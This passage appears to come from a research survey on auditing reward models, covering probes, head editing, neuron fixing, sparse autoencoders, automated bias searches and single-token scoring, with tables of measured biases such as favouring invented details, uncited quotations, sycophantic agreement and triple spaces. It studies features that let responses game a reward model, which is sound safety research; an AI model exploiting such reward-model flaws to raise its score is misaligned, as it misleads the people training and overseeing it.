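Fein and colleagues used RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, to check whether their correction reduced accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 70.1 per cent to 69.3 per cent when they removed the length, position and hedging probes together. A statistical test ruled out a loss of more than 5 points, a margin they chose because it roughly matches the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. A correction could therefore drop a leading model several places and still pass, but the largest losses they observed were about 2 points.

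Removing the length probe also had an effect outside mathematics. On RewardBench 2, it raised the rank correlation between response length and the Allen Institute model's scores from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues interpret the increase as undoing an overcorrection against long responses, which fits the mathematics results. But an auditor who had measured only the RewardBench 2 correlation would have concluded that the removal made a length bias worse.

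They also tested best-of-n selection with 64 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved by 3.6 points, while none of the other four changed by more than 0.2. The removal seems to have had little effect, good or bad, on modern reward models in this test.

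### Directions that carry useful information

The same method gave mixed results for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and built a probe from responses that agreed or disagreed with the suggestion. They then measured how often a reward model switched to a wrong suggestion on questions it had got right without one, and how often it switched to a correct suggestion on questions it had got wrong. The table shows both rates for the Allen Institute model, as percentages, before and after removal.

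| Benchmark | Gives way to a wrong user | Accepts a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC | 75.6 → 88.7 | 96.3 → 27.6 |
| MMLU | 50.0 → 36.2 | 82.6 → 37.2 |
| PlausibleQA | 26.5 → 23.2 | 70.1 → 27.5 |
| BigBench | 55.4 → 52.4 | 78.0 → 19.6 |

On GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of the grade-school mathematics problems, this model became worse on both measures, while the other four reward models gave way to wrong users less often. Across the five models and four benchmarks, removal lowered the rate of giving way to wrong users in 17 of 20 cases, but it also lowered the rate of accepting correct suggestions in 18.

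Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares its direction with signals the reward model needs. In support of this, a linear classifier trained on the hidden states could not cleanly separate agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one in any of the five models. This is unsurprising, since telling them apart requires knowing the answer. But a fixed bonus for agreement can't explain why the Allen Institute model agreed with wrong users more often on GSM8K-MC and also rejected correct suggestions more often. Either agreement involves several directions, or the probe also picked up something else.

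Stated confidence shows a similar problem. Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. In a well-calibrated model, this choice should correlate with whether the model can identify the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. Removing only half of the component left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35. Its preference for confident wording apparently contained information about correctness, which full removal discarded.

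### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) edits the reward head directly. When the head is linear, this is the same operation as null-space projection, as the equation for one probe showed. The two methods differ in how they choose the directions.

They first built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one that has a specific flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good responses. GPT-5-mini then wrote the flawed versions at almost exactly the same length, and law students reviewed them. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

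For each reward model, Liu and colleagues selected the three or four professional-domain flaws on which it performed worst. They took only the training pairs that fooled the reward model, meaning that the hacked response scored higher, and averaged the difference in hidden state between the hacked and the good response. With $P$ as the projection onto the resulting directions, the edited head is

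$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

The average of $h_{\text{hacked}} - h_{\text{good}}$ had a cosine similarity of −0.05 with the reward head $w$ across all training pairs, and +0.24 across only the fooled pairs, in which the reward model scored the hacked response higher. The paper takes the increase as a sign that fooled pairs better isolate what the reward model rewards. But selecting these pairs guarantees some of the increase, because $w^\top(h_{\text{hacked}} - h_{\text{good}})$ is the hacked response's lead in score, which is positive in every fooled pair. Any property that happened to accompany a high score in those pairs would also end up in the direction. The sample is also small. Each flaw has about 20 training pairs, so a reward model that ranks 70 per cent of them correctly leaves about six fooled pairs.

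The test pairs provide better evidence. Across eight reward models, the edit raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by 15 to 36 percentage points for the targeted flaws. Liu and colleagues write that accuracy on the other flaws also rose for all eight models, but in their main results table it fell for three, by up to 1.9 points. Accuracy also rose for seven of the eight on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, though this check wasn't fully independent because the researchers considered RM-Bench results when choosing $\alpha$. The RM-Bench average can also hide losses in individual domains. For one 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy doubled on chat but fell from 36 to 29 per cent on mathematics.

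All eight chosen values of $\alpha$ range from 1.1 to 2.5. Any value above 1 penalises the directions instead of only removing their effect. At $\alpha = 2.5$, a direction that had added one point to the score now subtracts one and a half. This may be a good way to repair a reward model, but it is a weaker test of an attribution than removal, because penalising a direction that accompanies the flaw could improve accuracy even if that direction had contributed little to the original error.

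Liu and colleagues also split the hacking directions into a style part and a remainder, estimating the style part by comparing long and short good responses. Removing style alone lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, and removing the remainder alone raised it by 5.3, but removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. They infer that the parts interact. But an additive score can produce the same pattern, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Suppose a hacked response gains 0.5 over the other response from style and 0.5 from the remainder, and loses 0.4 for everything else, so it leads by 0.6. Removing either part leaves it ahead by 0.1, but removing both puts it behind by 0.4.

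Editing the head needs little data, but it isn't clearly better than retraining on well-chosen examples. He et al. fine-tuned FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 on rewrites that added suspected biases to rejected responses, which raised its accuracy on the RewardHackBench test pairs from 70.2 to 77.8 per cent. Combining the per-category results from Liu et al. gives 78.8 per cent for the same model after the edit, although they estimated their directions from the benchmark's own training pairs.

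### Fixing individual neurons

A change to the head comes after the rest of the network has finished its work. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, intervene earlier with a method called CIRM. They run 500 examples through a reward model and correlate every neuron's activation with five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt's wording, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations and fix them at their median activation $m^*$. The difference in score between two responses then becomes

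$$R(x,y_1; m^*) - R(x,y_2; m^*),$$

which statisticians call a controlled direct effect. Because the neurons have the same values for both responses, they can't contribute to the difference.

CIRM had little effect on accuracy. One test used pairs in which the better response was the shorter one, so that a preference for length would lead to errors. CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy on these pairs from 77.93 to 78.02 per cent. Subtracting a penalty for each character raised it to 85.12 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs in which the better response was longer. CIRM avoided that loss but left most of the errors on the first set of pairs uncorrected.

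Shinoda and colleagues found larger gains in language models trained on preferences labelled by the modified reward models. They also report that the selected neurons are mostly in early layers, which suggests where the network registers features such as length. But the tiny change in FsfairX's accuracy is poor evidence that those neurons carry the preference for such features. The search fixed only about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons, so later layers could probably still recover a response's length from the others.

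### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and neuron correlations require the auditor to name the feature first. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues trained on differences between responses, can instead be trained on a reward model's hidden states. It approximates $h$ as $\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i f_i$, where each $f_i$ is a learned direction and $z_i$ is how active it is. Applied just before a linear head, it splits the score into

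$$R = w^\top b + \sum_i z_i\,(w^\top f_i) + w^\top(h - \hat h).$$

The last term is the part of the score that the autoencoder does not explain, and an auditor should report it. If the autoencoder reads an earlier layer, the features affect the score through the network's remaining layers, so the auditor has to switch features off and rerun the network to measure their effects.

In an early attempt, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on a 7-billion-parameter reward model and looked for the features that raised or lowered the reward most. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues briefly tried a similar approach on much smaller models. One commenter on Riggs and Brinkmann's post found the features very superficial and doubted that a reward model should penalise web links in themselves. The reward model may be poor and really rely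 on such features, or the autoencoder may have missed deeper ones. According to the same discussion, autoencoders are also useful in rewriting experiments because they can reveal unintended changes, such as when an edit meant to shorten a response also removes its final full stop.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build a sparse autoencoder into the reward model. They train it on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, discard the later layers, and fit a linear head to the features. The score is then exactly $\sum_i z_i w_i$, where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Changing $w_i$ affects only the scores of responses in which feature $i$ is active. This gives an auditor a complete list of coefficients, but for a new reward model rather than one already in use.

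The names of the features are less certain than their coefficients. GPT-4o describes each feature based on passages that activate it. It linked one positively weighted feature to calculations and programming, but two of the three passages that Zhang and colleagues print for this feature end in a boxed final answer, so the feature could also respond to finished solutions.

Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found that kind of confusion in a related setting. They trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations during high-reward and low-reward reasoning, and some features separated the two groups well. But 99 per cent of the high-reward solutions had a boxed answer, compared with 69 per cent of the low-reward ones, and simple cues such as length and the box also separated the groups fairly well. Nagilla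 and colleagues conclude that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete, not how good the reasoning was.

Other researchers use autoencoders to study particular kinds of failure. *SAFER* (2025) identifies safety-related features in a reward model, then tests these features by using them to corrupt or clean the model's preference data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, look for features that predict preferences but become unreliable when someone paraphrases a response or inserts a fixed pattern. Wang and colleagues first tried autoencoders too, but found them less fruitful and had language models propose biases instead.

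### Features without a single direction

A probe direction $p$ can identify a feature perfectly and still have no effect on the score. If $p$ is orthogonal to the head's weights $w$, so that $w^\top p = 0$, removing the component along $p$ leaves the score unchanged. High accuracy at detecting length therefore doesn't show that the reward model rewards length along that direction.

Fein and colleagues provide a likely example. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states to separate padded from concise solutions, removed the direction it used, and trained another. Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random padded solution above a random concise one. For the Skywork Llama model, AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, so one direction held nearly all the linear information about length. Yet removing the length probe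 closed only 2 points of the 7.5-point gap between the model's accuracy on concise and padded solutions. The classifier's direction and the probe aren't identical, but most of this model's penalty for padding seems to have come from something else, perhaps from how it scored the repetitive content.

A feature can also occupy several directions. After Fein and colleagues removed the first direction from the smallest Skywork model (0.6 billion parameters), a second classifier still separated padded from concise solutions with an AUC of 0.770. An auditor who removes one direction from such a model and sees little change can't conclude that length has little weight.

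The relevant direction may also differ between prompts. Lists raised the Skywork Llama model's scores on how-to prompts but not on mixed ones, so a probe built from mixed prompts might find a direction that represents the presence of lists but has little to do with the higher scores. When Fein and colleagues moved from mathematics to open-ended prompts, they built a new length probe from the longest and shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. The new probe brought the correlation between length and reward closer to zero for all five models. But longer responses to open-ended prompts may also contain more information, so this probe was more likely than the first to remove some of the reward for content.

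## Searching for overweighted features nobody has listed

Rewriting, probes and regression on labelled features can measure a feature only after someone has thought of it. Few auditors would think to check whether tripling the spaces between words raises a score. To find features like this, researchers either ask language models to propose many candidates and then test each one, or search directly for responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

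### Proposing and testing in rounds

Wang and colleagues, who presented their search at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, look for features that a reward model prefers and a judge model disprefers. Write $\Delta(A)$ for the average treatment effect of feature $A$ on the score. Write $J(A)$ for the share of pairs in which the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. Feature $A$ is then a bias if

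$$\Delta(A) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(A) < 0.5.$$

This definition covers only disagreements about direction. If the judge and the reward model both score responses with lists higher, but the reward model gives lists three times the weight the designers intended, the search discards that feature. The search also misses underweighted features, though an auditor could look for some of them by reversing both conditions.

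The search runs separately on each of 20 topics that the researchers wrote down, such as Python debugging, dream interpretation and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. For each topic it goes through these steps:

1. Six open-weight language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that separate high scores from low ones. Another call merges proposals that mean the same thing, which leaves at most 64.
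3. GPT-5-mini rewrites responses to have each feature, and the reward model and the judge compare the versions.
4. The program keeps the 16 candidates closest to the Pareto frontier.
5. A language model writes four variations of each of the 16, and the program goes back to step 3. After five rounds of testing, it keeps ten candidates.

In step 2, Wang and colleagues reverse the scores and ask a language model which features are more common in the answers that now score low. The language model therefore looks for faults, and those it lists seem to raise the real score. They don't tell the language model that the aim is to find reward-model biases, because it might then repeat biases described in its training data.

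A candidate feature is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate both raises the score more and is preferred less often by the judge. Suppose feature A raises the score by 2.0 and the judge prefers it in 45 per cent of pairs. The figures for B are 0.9 and 10 per cent, and for C they are 0.8 and 30 per cent. C is off the frontier because B raises the score more and the judge prefers it less often. A and B both stay on the frontier because neither does better than the other on both measures.

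The researchers then test the last ten candidates on new prompts with three rewriters. Adding the feature must raise the reward model's score, and the judge must prefer the response without it, both at $p < 0.05$ after multiplying the p-value by the number of candidates tested. The researchers remove duplicates and any features they don't consider undesirable, then test the rest on unseen prompts. To get the combined p-value in this final test, they double the second-smallest of the three rewriters' p-values and multiply it by the number of features tested, so at least two rewriters must show the effect.

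To save money in the search, Wang and colleagues estimate each feature's effect from one rewrite instead of two. They use the original response as the version without the feature, since most of the sampled responses lack it.

### Ten biases in one reward model

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of the 20 topics produced a total of 17 candidates for the final test. Ten of these, from five topics, were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest value across the three rewriters.

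| Topic | Feature | Change in score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotation from a named official, with no citation | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
| The model's consciousness | Brief explanations in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% |
| Political opinions | Opening that claims to be objective and unbiased | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36–41% |
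| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical requests | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12–33% |
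| Unethical requests | Common mistakes that lead to discovery | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

The idea of triple spaces came from a typo in one sampled response. The next table shows how the idea developed over the rounds, with effects measured on small batches of prompts.

| Round | Candidate | Change in score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
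| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

Typos and doubled words lowered the score, so neither was a bias. A search that kept only the candidates that raised the score most would probably have dropped both and never reached the spaces. Typos and doubled words presumably stayed in because the judge rated them so poorly that few candidates could beat them on both measures.

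Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect was positive on 13 and negative on seven, ranging from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The plain average over all 20 is only 0.07, so mixing the topics would have hidden this bias, much as mixed prompts hid the bonus for lists.

For questions about made-up events, the search found that the reward model favoured uncited quotations. When a user asked whether a newspaper had printed a correction, for example, one rewrite added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief called Jane Doe. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they wrote a feature by hand that covered any specific invented details that are not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points (±0.51), but the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6 per cent of pairs. Because the search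 had described only a special case of a real problem, auditors should read the pairs behind a finding before they write a correction for it.

Some of the other findings may have a simpler explanation. Many of the printed pairs start from a bare refusal. For example, when a user asks how to sneak into a sold-out concert, the original response declines in one sentence, and the rewrite adds that nervous behaviour and mismatched identification tend to get people caught. The reward model may favour any relevant sentence added to such a short answer. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length to these refusals would test this.

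The search also favours features that look strong in GPT-5-mini's rewrites, because that model wrote all the pairs used in the search. In the final test, its rewrites gave the largest increase in score for 12 of the 17 features, about twice as many as expected if the three rewriters were interchangeable. The test correctly rejected one of these features, long, multi-sentence bullets in TikTok ideas, which raised the score by 6.37 points in GPT-5-mini's rewrites but by less than one point in those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

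However, the final test checks the reward model and the judge separately, so a feature can count as a bias even if the higher score comes from one rewriter's versions and the judge's preference against the feature comes from another's. The rewriters disagreed in this way on encouragement to gather evidence and on mentions of common mistakes that lead to discovery. For both features, the judge preferred the version with the feature slightly more often than not in Claude's rewrites, and the feature had no clear effect on the score in Grok's. Only GPT-5-mini's rewrites showed both a higher score and a judge preference against the feature, so these two results are weaker than the other eight.

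### How the verdict depends on the judge

Of the ten features, advice to see a mental health professional had the largest effect on the score, and many designers would want a reward model to favour it. OpenAI's Model Spec includes similar guidance for when a user describes dizzy spells. But in the printed examples, the users believe that contrails hide a population-control programme or that Tupac is alive in Cuba, and none of them mentions distress. The rewriters still added the advice, beginning with "if this is causing you distress" or similar words.

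The judge's dislike makes sense here, because the advice could suggest that the user is unwell. But that doesn't show that the reward model overweights such advice when the user is frightened. An auditor could test this by writing one set of prompts in which the user is distressed and another in which the user is convinced but not distressed, then measuring how much weight the reward model gives the advice in each set.

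Other verdicts are just as open to dispute. Telling someone who wants to cheat how to report cheating may be responsible or preachy. Encouraging a conspiracy theorist to gather evidence may teach a good habit or strengthen the belief.

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, because they consider their examples clearly undesirable to people. This is convincing for triple spaces, which the judge preferred in 2 per cent of pairs, but less so for the opening that claims objectivity, which it preferred in roughly 40 per cent. Judge models also overweight some features, so another judge could plausibly prefer that opening in more than half of pairs, which would remove it from the list.

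An overweighted feature can also be missed when the judge has no preference about it. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points, but the judge preferred the version with the phrase in exactly 50 per cent of pairs, whichever rewriter had added it. This is not a bias by Wang and colleagues' definition, though a designer who thinks the phrase is worth nothing would still call it overweighted.

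### Is it worth searching in rounds?

An auditor can also propose many features at once and test each one once, rather than varying the best candidates. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches with a fixed budget of 320 proposed features per topic. The deepest search had five rounds with four variations of each candidate, an intermediate one had three rounds with eight variations, and the flat search tested all 320 in a single round.

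Each search's result was the sum of the score effects of the features that passed validation. A feature counted for less if its description resembled that of a stronger one, so that ten wordings of the same bias would not count ten times. Six topics produced features that passed. The five-round search did best overall, followed by the three-round search and then the flat one.

Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once and say that firm conclusions would need more runs. The trend was roughly the same across the six topics, which is some evidence that it was not luck. The triple spaces also show how rounds can help, since no sampled response contained them and the idea arose only as a variation.

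Even a deep search can miss features. Wang and colleagues discourage candidates that would require major changes to a response, because the rewriters could not isolate them. The search is therefore unlikely to propose general helpfulness. The first proposals can describe only what some sampled response contains, and this limit also showed up in their test with planted biases. Someone also still has to list the topics, though not the features. The cost of the judge kept the study to the Skywork-V2 family, so it does not show how common such biases are in other reward models.

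### Training a model to propose explanations

The search by Wang and colleagues starts over for each topic. RewardExplainer (He and colleagues, September 2026) instead trains a language model to explain a given reward model's choices. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses that the reward model has scored, then writes a few short descriptions of how the higher-scoring one differs.

In the first stage of training, GPT-4o writes explanations for about 4,800 pairs of responses, and the explainer, a smaller language model with 4 to 12 billion parameters, learns to imitate them. In the second stage, the explainer writes several candidate explanations for each of 4,000 pairs. GPT-5.4-mini makes the two test edits for every candidate, adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Finally, He and colleagues train the explainer to make explanations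 that pass both tests more likely, using an equal number that fail as bad examples.

The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed both edits on new pairs, for three reward models. For the trained explainers, it shows the best of three versions built on different language models.

| Source of the explanations | FsfairX | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 21.1 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
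| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| Explainer after imitation only | 33.0 | 27.7 | 39.9 |
| Explainer after feedback from edits | 48.4 | 41.4 | 45.3 |

The contrastive explanations come from the fixed attribute list of Jiang, Bewley and colleagues. An explainer trained only by imitation was about as good as GPT-4o on two reward models and worse on the third, so most of the improvement came from the edits. The largest lead over GPT-4o was 13 points, on FsfairX. On RM-Mistral, He and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and one version of the explainer beat GPT-4o by an average of 6.3 points.

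Any change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests, so 48 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The contrastive attributes did worse than that on FsfairX, passing each single edit only 27 to 28 per cent of the time, whereas random movements would pass about half. Many of these failures therefore probably come from attributes that did not distinguish the two responses, or from edits that left the score unchanged.

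Another of their tests shows how easily an explanation can sound right. A judge model was given one explanation and the two responses, without the scores, and had to pick the response that fitted the explanation better. With the best explainer for FsfairX, it picked the higher-scoring response 91.6 per cent of the time. So nearly all the explanations described a real difference between the responses, but only about half described a difference that moved the score both up and down.

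After confirming that a feature raises a reward model's score, an auditor still needs to know whether the designers intended to reward it that much. For example, RM-Mistral scored two wrong answers to the equation $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, whose solution is $v = -1$. It gave 4.8 points to a step-by-step solution that arrives at $v = 24$, and 2.4 points to a bare answer of $v = 4$. Removing the steps from the first response lowered its score by 3.6 points, and adding steps to the second raised its score by 1.3. RM-Mistral clearly rewards worked steps here, even though these steps contained errors, but designers would want to reward worked steps on most mathematics questions.

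To find likely biases, He and colleagues keep an explanation only if it passes both edits and comes from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 then groups and filters what is left. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, this produced six suspects:

- padding
- polished or prestigious language
- repeating the user's context
- broadening the scope of the answer
- assertive wording
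- precise statements of uncertainty

Using human choices as the reference avoids relying on the judge's preferences, but one choice per pair is noisy, and the person may have objected to something other than the feature named in the explanation.

It is also doubtful that all six suspects are discoveries. The instructions for writing explanations list unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and three of the six closely match these examples. About a fifth of the training pairs came from data sets built around known ways of fooling reward models, including the pairs by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues. Wang and colleagues were stricter and gave the proposing model no such hints in its instructions.

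He and colleagues also summarised RM-Mistral's preferences over 100 pairs as 15 general tendencies. One is to prefer plain answers without digressions, and another is to prefer answers that add broader context. Both can be true on different prompts, but neither description includes a weight, so an auditor would have to measure the weights over many responses.

Retraining provides another check on the suspected biases. He and colleagues fine-tuned FsfairX on an equal mixture of ordinary preference pairs and pairs whose rejected responses had the suspected biases. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench rose by 7.6 points, compared with 4.6 points when they used the same amount of ordinary data alone, so the suspected biases account for only about 3 points of the gain. For the Skywork model, the mixture was only 0.4 points better than ordinary data.

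### Scoring every one-word answer

If responses are limited to one token, an auditor can score every possible response without anyone having to propose what to test. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open-weight reward models, scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

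Most of the highest-scoring answers were unsurprising, such as "love" and "freedom". But one 3-billion-parameter reward model gave "homosexuals" a score of −11.31, lower than "jihadists" (−11.06) and every other token except a fragment of code. None of these is a sensible answer to the question, but neither are most other tokens, so that doesn't explain why "homosexuals" ranked so low. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear mainly in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data, which would teach a reward model to penalise the words themselves.

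They compared the scores with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices about which of two things they rank higher, covering more than 7,000 items. "Black people" was around 200th in the human ranking, but its average rank across the reward models was 6,591st. The visitors are probably not representative and could see pictures, so small differences mean little, but this one is far too large to dismiss for those reasons. The reward models also differed from one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.55 between two models. The average correlation between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29.

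Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, so Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word is. With that control, the effect remained significant in eight of the ten models when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, in five when it asked for the greatest, and in two when it asked for the best. They suspect reward models inherit this preference from the language models they are built on. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), applies the same token search and adds controlled training experiments.

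A search over single tokens can show which words raise or lower a reward model's score, but it can't show the effect of flattery, structure or invented evidence, which need longer text. A penalty on a word that stands alone also doesn't show how much that word lowers the score of a whole paragraph. The search is an easy way to get a list of suspicious words, which an auditor can then test by substituting them into ordinary responses.

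### Writing responses that the reward model gets wrong

Trying every response of 20 tokens would be impossible, but the reward model's own scores can guide the search. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, generate text one token at a time and choose tokens that push the score in the wrong direction. To find bad responses with high scores, they first train a language model $\pi^-$ on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it writes bad responses. At each step they take its $k$ most probable next tokens and choose

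$$\arg\max_{v}\;\big[R(x, y_{<i}\,v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i})\big],$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $v$ is a candidate token and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. To find good responses with low scores, they start from a language model trained on the correct labels and choose tokens that lower the score. Their illustration is a refusal to explain how to make a bomb, in which the search picks "DANGEROUS" in capitals because that scores lower than the same word in small letters.

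The formula applies the reward model to unfinished text, although reward models are trained on complete responses. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this as an approximation that has worked in earlier research. They also use Google's Gemini to check that a response written to be good actually is good, so this method depends on a judge as well.

They tried it on 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on hh-rlhf and on BeaverTails, a safety data set. The method was better than random edits, or edits based on the attributes of Jiang and colleagues, at finding good responses with wrongly low scores. It had no clear advantage at finding bad responses with high scores. When they added corrected examples based on 5 per cent of the training pairs and retrained, the reward models were generally more robust to padding, repetition and misspelt harmful words. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly,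 from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on hh-rlhf and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on BeaverTails.

Pathmanathan and Huang point out that their method finds failures but not the reasons for them. If a refusal with odd capitals gets a low score, the cause could be the capitals, the word choice or the sentence structure. An auditor could give such responses to a model that proposes features, like the one in Wang and colleagues' search, which could then propose features that ordinary samples rarely contain. The auditor would still need to test each proposed feature on ordinary responses, because text written to make one reward model score it wrongly may contain combinations of features that a policy would never produce.

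## The features that current reward models overweight and underweight

Most public audits cover open-weight reward models, because anyone can run them on responses they choose. The table lists the features for which these audits report the size of the bias. Nearly all the rows concern text, but *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audits reward models that score generated images. The sizes are on different scales, so a bigger number in one row doesn't mean a bigger bias.

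| Feature | Direction | Size | Reward models | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in maths solutions | Four newer models penalise it, one from 2023 rewards it | Accuracy 7.5 to 25.0 points lower; 34.2 higher for the 2023 model | 5 | Padded and concise correct solutions | Fein and colleagues |
| Length | Overweighted | Preferred in 60.1% of pairs; people 33.7% | 4 | Votes on counterfactual pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
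| Hedging | Underweighted | Accuracy 9.4 to 30.6 points lower | 5 | A hedge before the answer | Fein and colleagues |
| Agreement with a wrong user | Overweighted | Gave way on 24 to 63% of questions | 5 | A wrong suggestion in the prompt | Fein and colleagues |
| Agreement with an opinion | Close to people on average | Disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs | 4 | Votes on counterfactual pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
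| Lists | Depends on the prompts | 0.02 points on mixed prompts, 2.30 on how-to prompts | 1 | Rewrites | Wang and colleagues |
| Jargon | Overweighted | Preferred in 47.5% of pairs; people 20.9% | 4 | Votes on counterfactual pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Vagueness | Overweighted | Preferred in about 61% of pairs | 4 | Votes on counterfactual pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Invented details | Overweighted | 2.52 points on questions about made-up events | 1 | Rewrites | Wang and colleagues |
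| Position of the answer among the options | Overweighted | Accuracy varies across positions by 0.8 to 27.7 points (standard deviation) | 5 | Moving the correct answer | Fein and colleagues |
| Similarity to one language model's style | Unclear | Mean absolute correlation 0.08 to 0.12 | 5 | Correlation with likelihood | Fein and colleagues |
| Words for minority groups | Underweighted | "Black people" ranks 6,591st; about 200th for people | 10 | Scoring single tokens | Christian and colleagues |
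| White subjects in images | Strongly overweighted by two models | 76 and 89% of other subjects came out White | 5 | Optimising images | Abdel Magid and colleagues |
| Words for agency or communion | Depends on the base model | 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations | 10 | Scoring single words | *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* |

Two of these biases have the same direction in all five text reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. On average, a hedge lowers the score of a wrong answer when it should raise it, and a user's wrong suggestion shifts the reward model's preference towards the wrong answer. Padding and answer position also affect the score in all five models, but the direction varies between models. The effect of invented details has appeared in only one reward model so far, and Wang and colleagues searched only that model's family.

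Even where several models agree, their results are less independent than they seem. All four of Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models were trained on the same Skywork preference dataset. Three of Fein and colleagues' five models belong to the later Skywork-V2 series, as does the model that Wang and colleagues searched. A quirk in how Skywork collects preferences could therefore affect most rows of the table.

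### The dispute over length

Audits from 2023 and 2024 mostly found that reward models favour long answers, and *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) still describes length bias this way. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects with double rewrites than with naive averages, which suggests that the earlier result arose partly because longer answers were better in other ways. But four of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave padded answers lower scores.

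In their length test, an unbiased reward model should prefer a correct maths solution to a wrong one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or padded to nearly three times the length. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct one. The last two columns show how length correlates with score for the same models on ordinary responses. One is a rank correlation over all the responses in RewardBench 2, and the other is the average correlation among 64 responses to the same prompt, for prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions.

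| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Correlation across prompts | Correlation within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Allen Institute | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork Llama | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |

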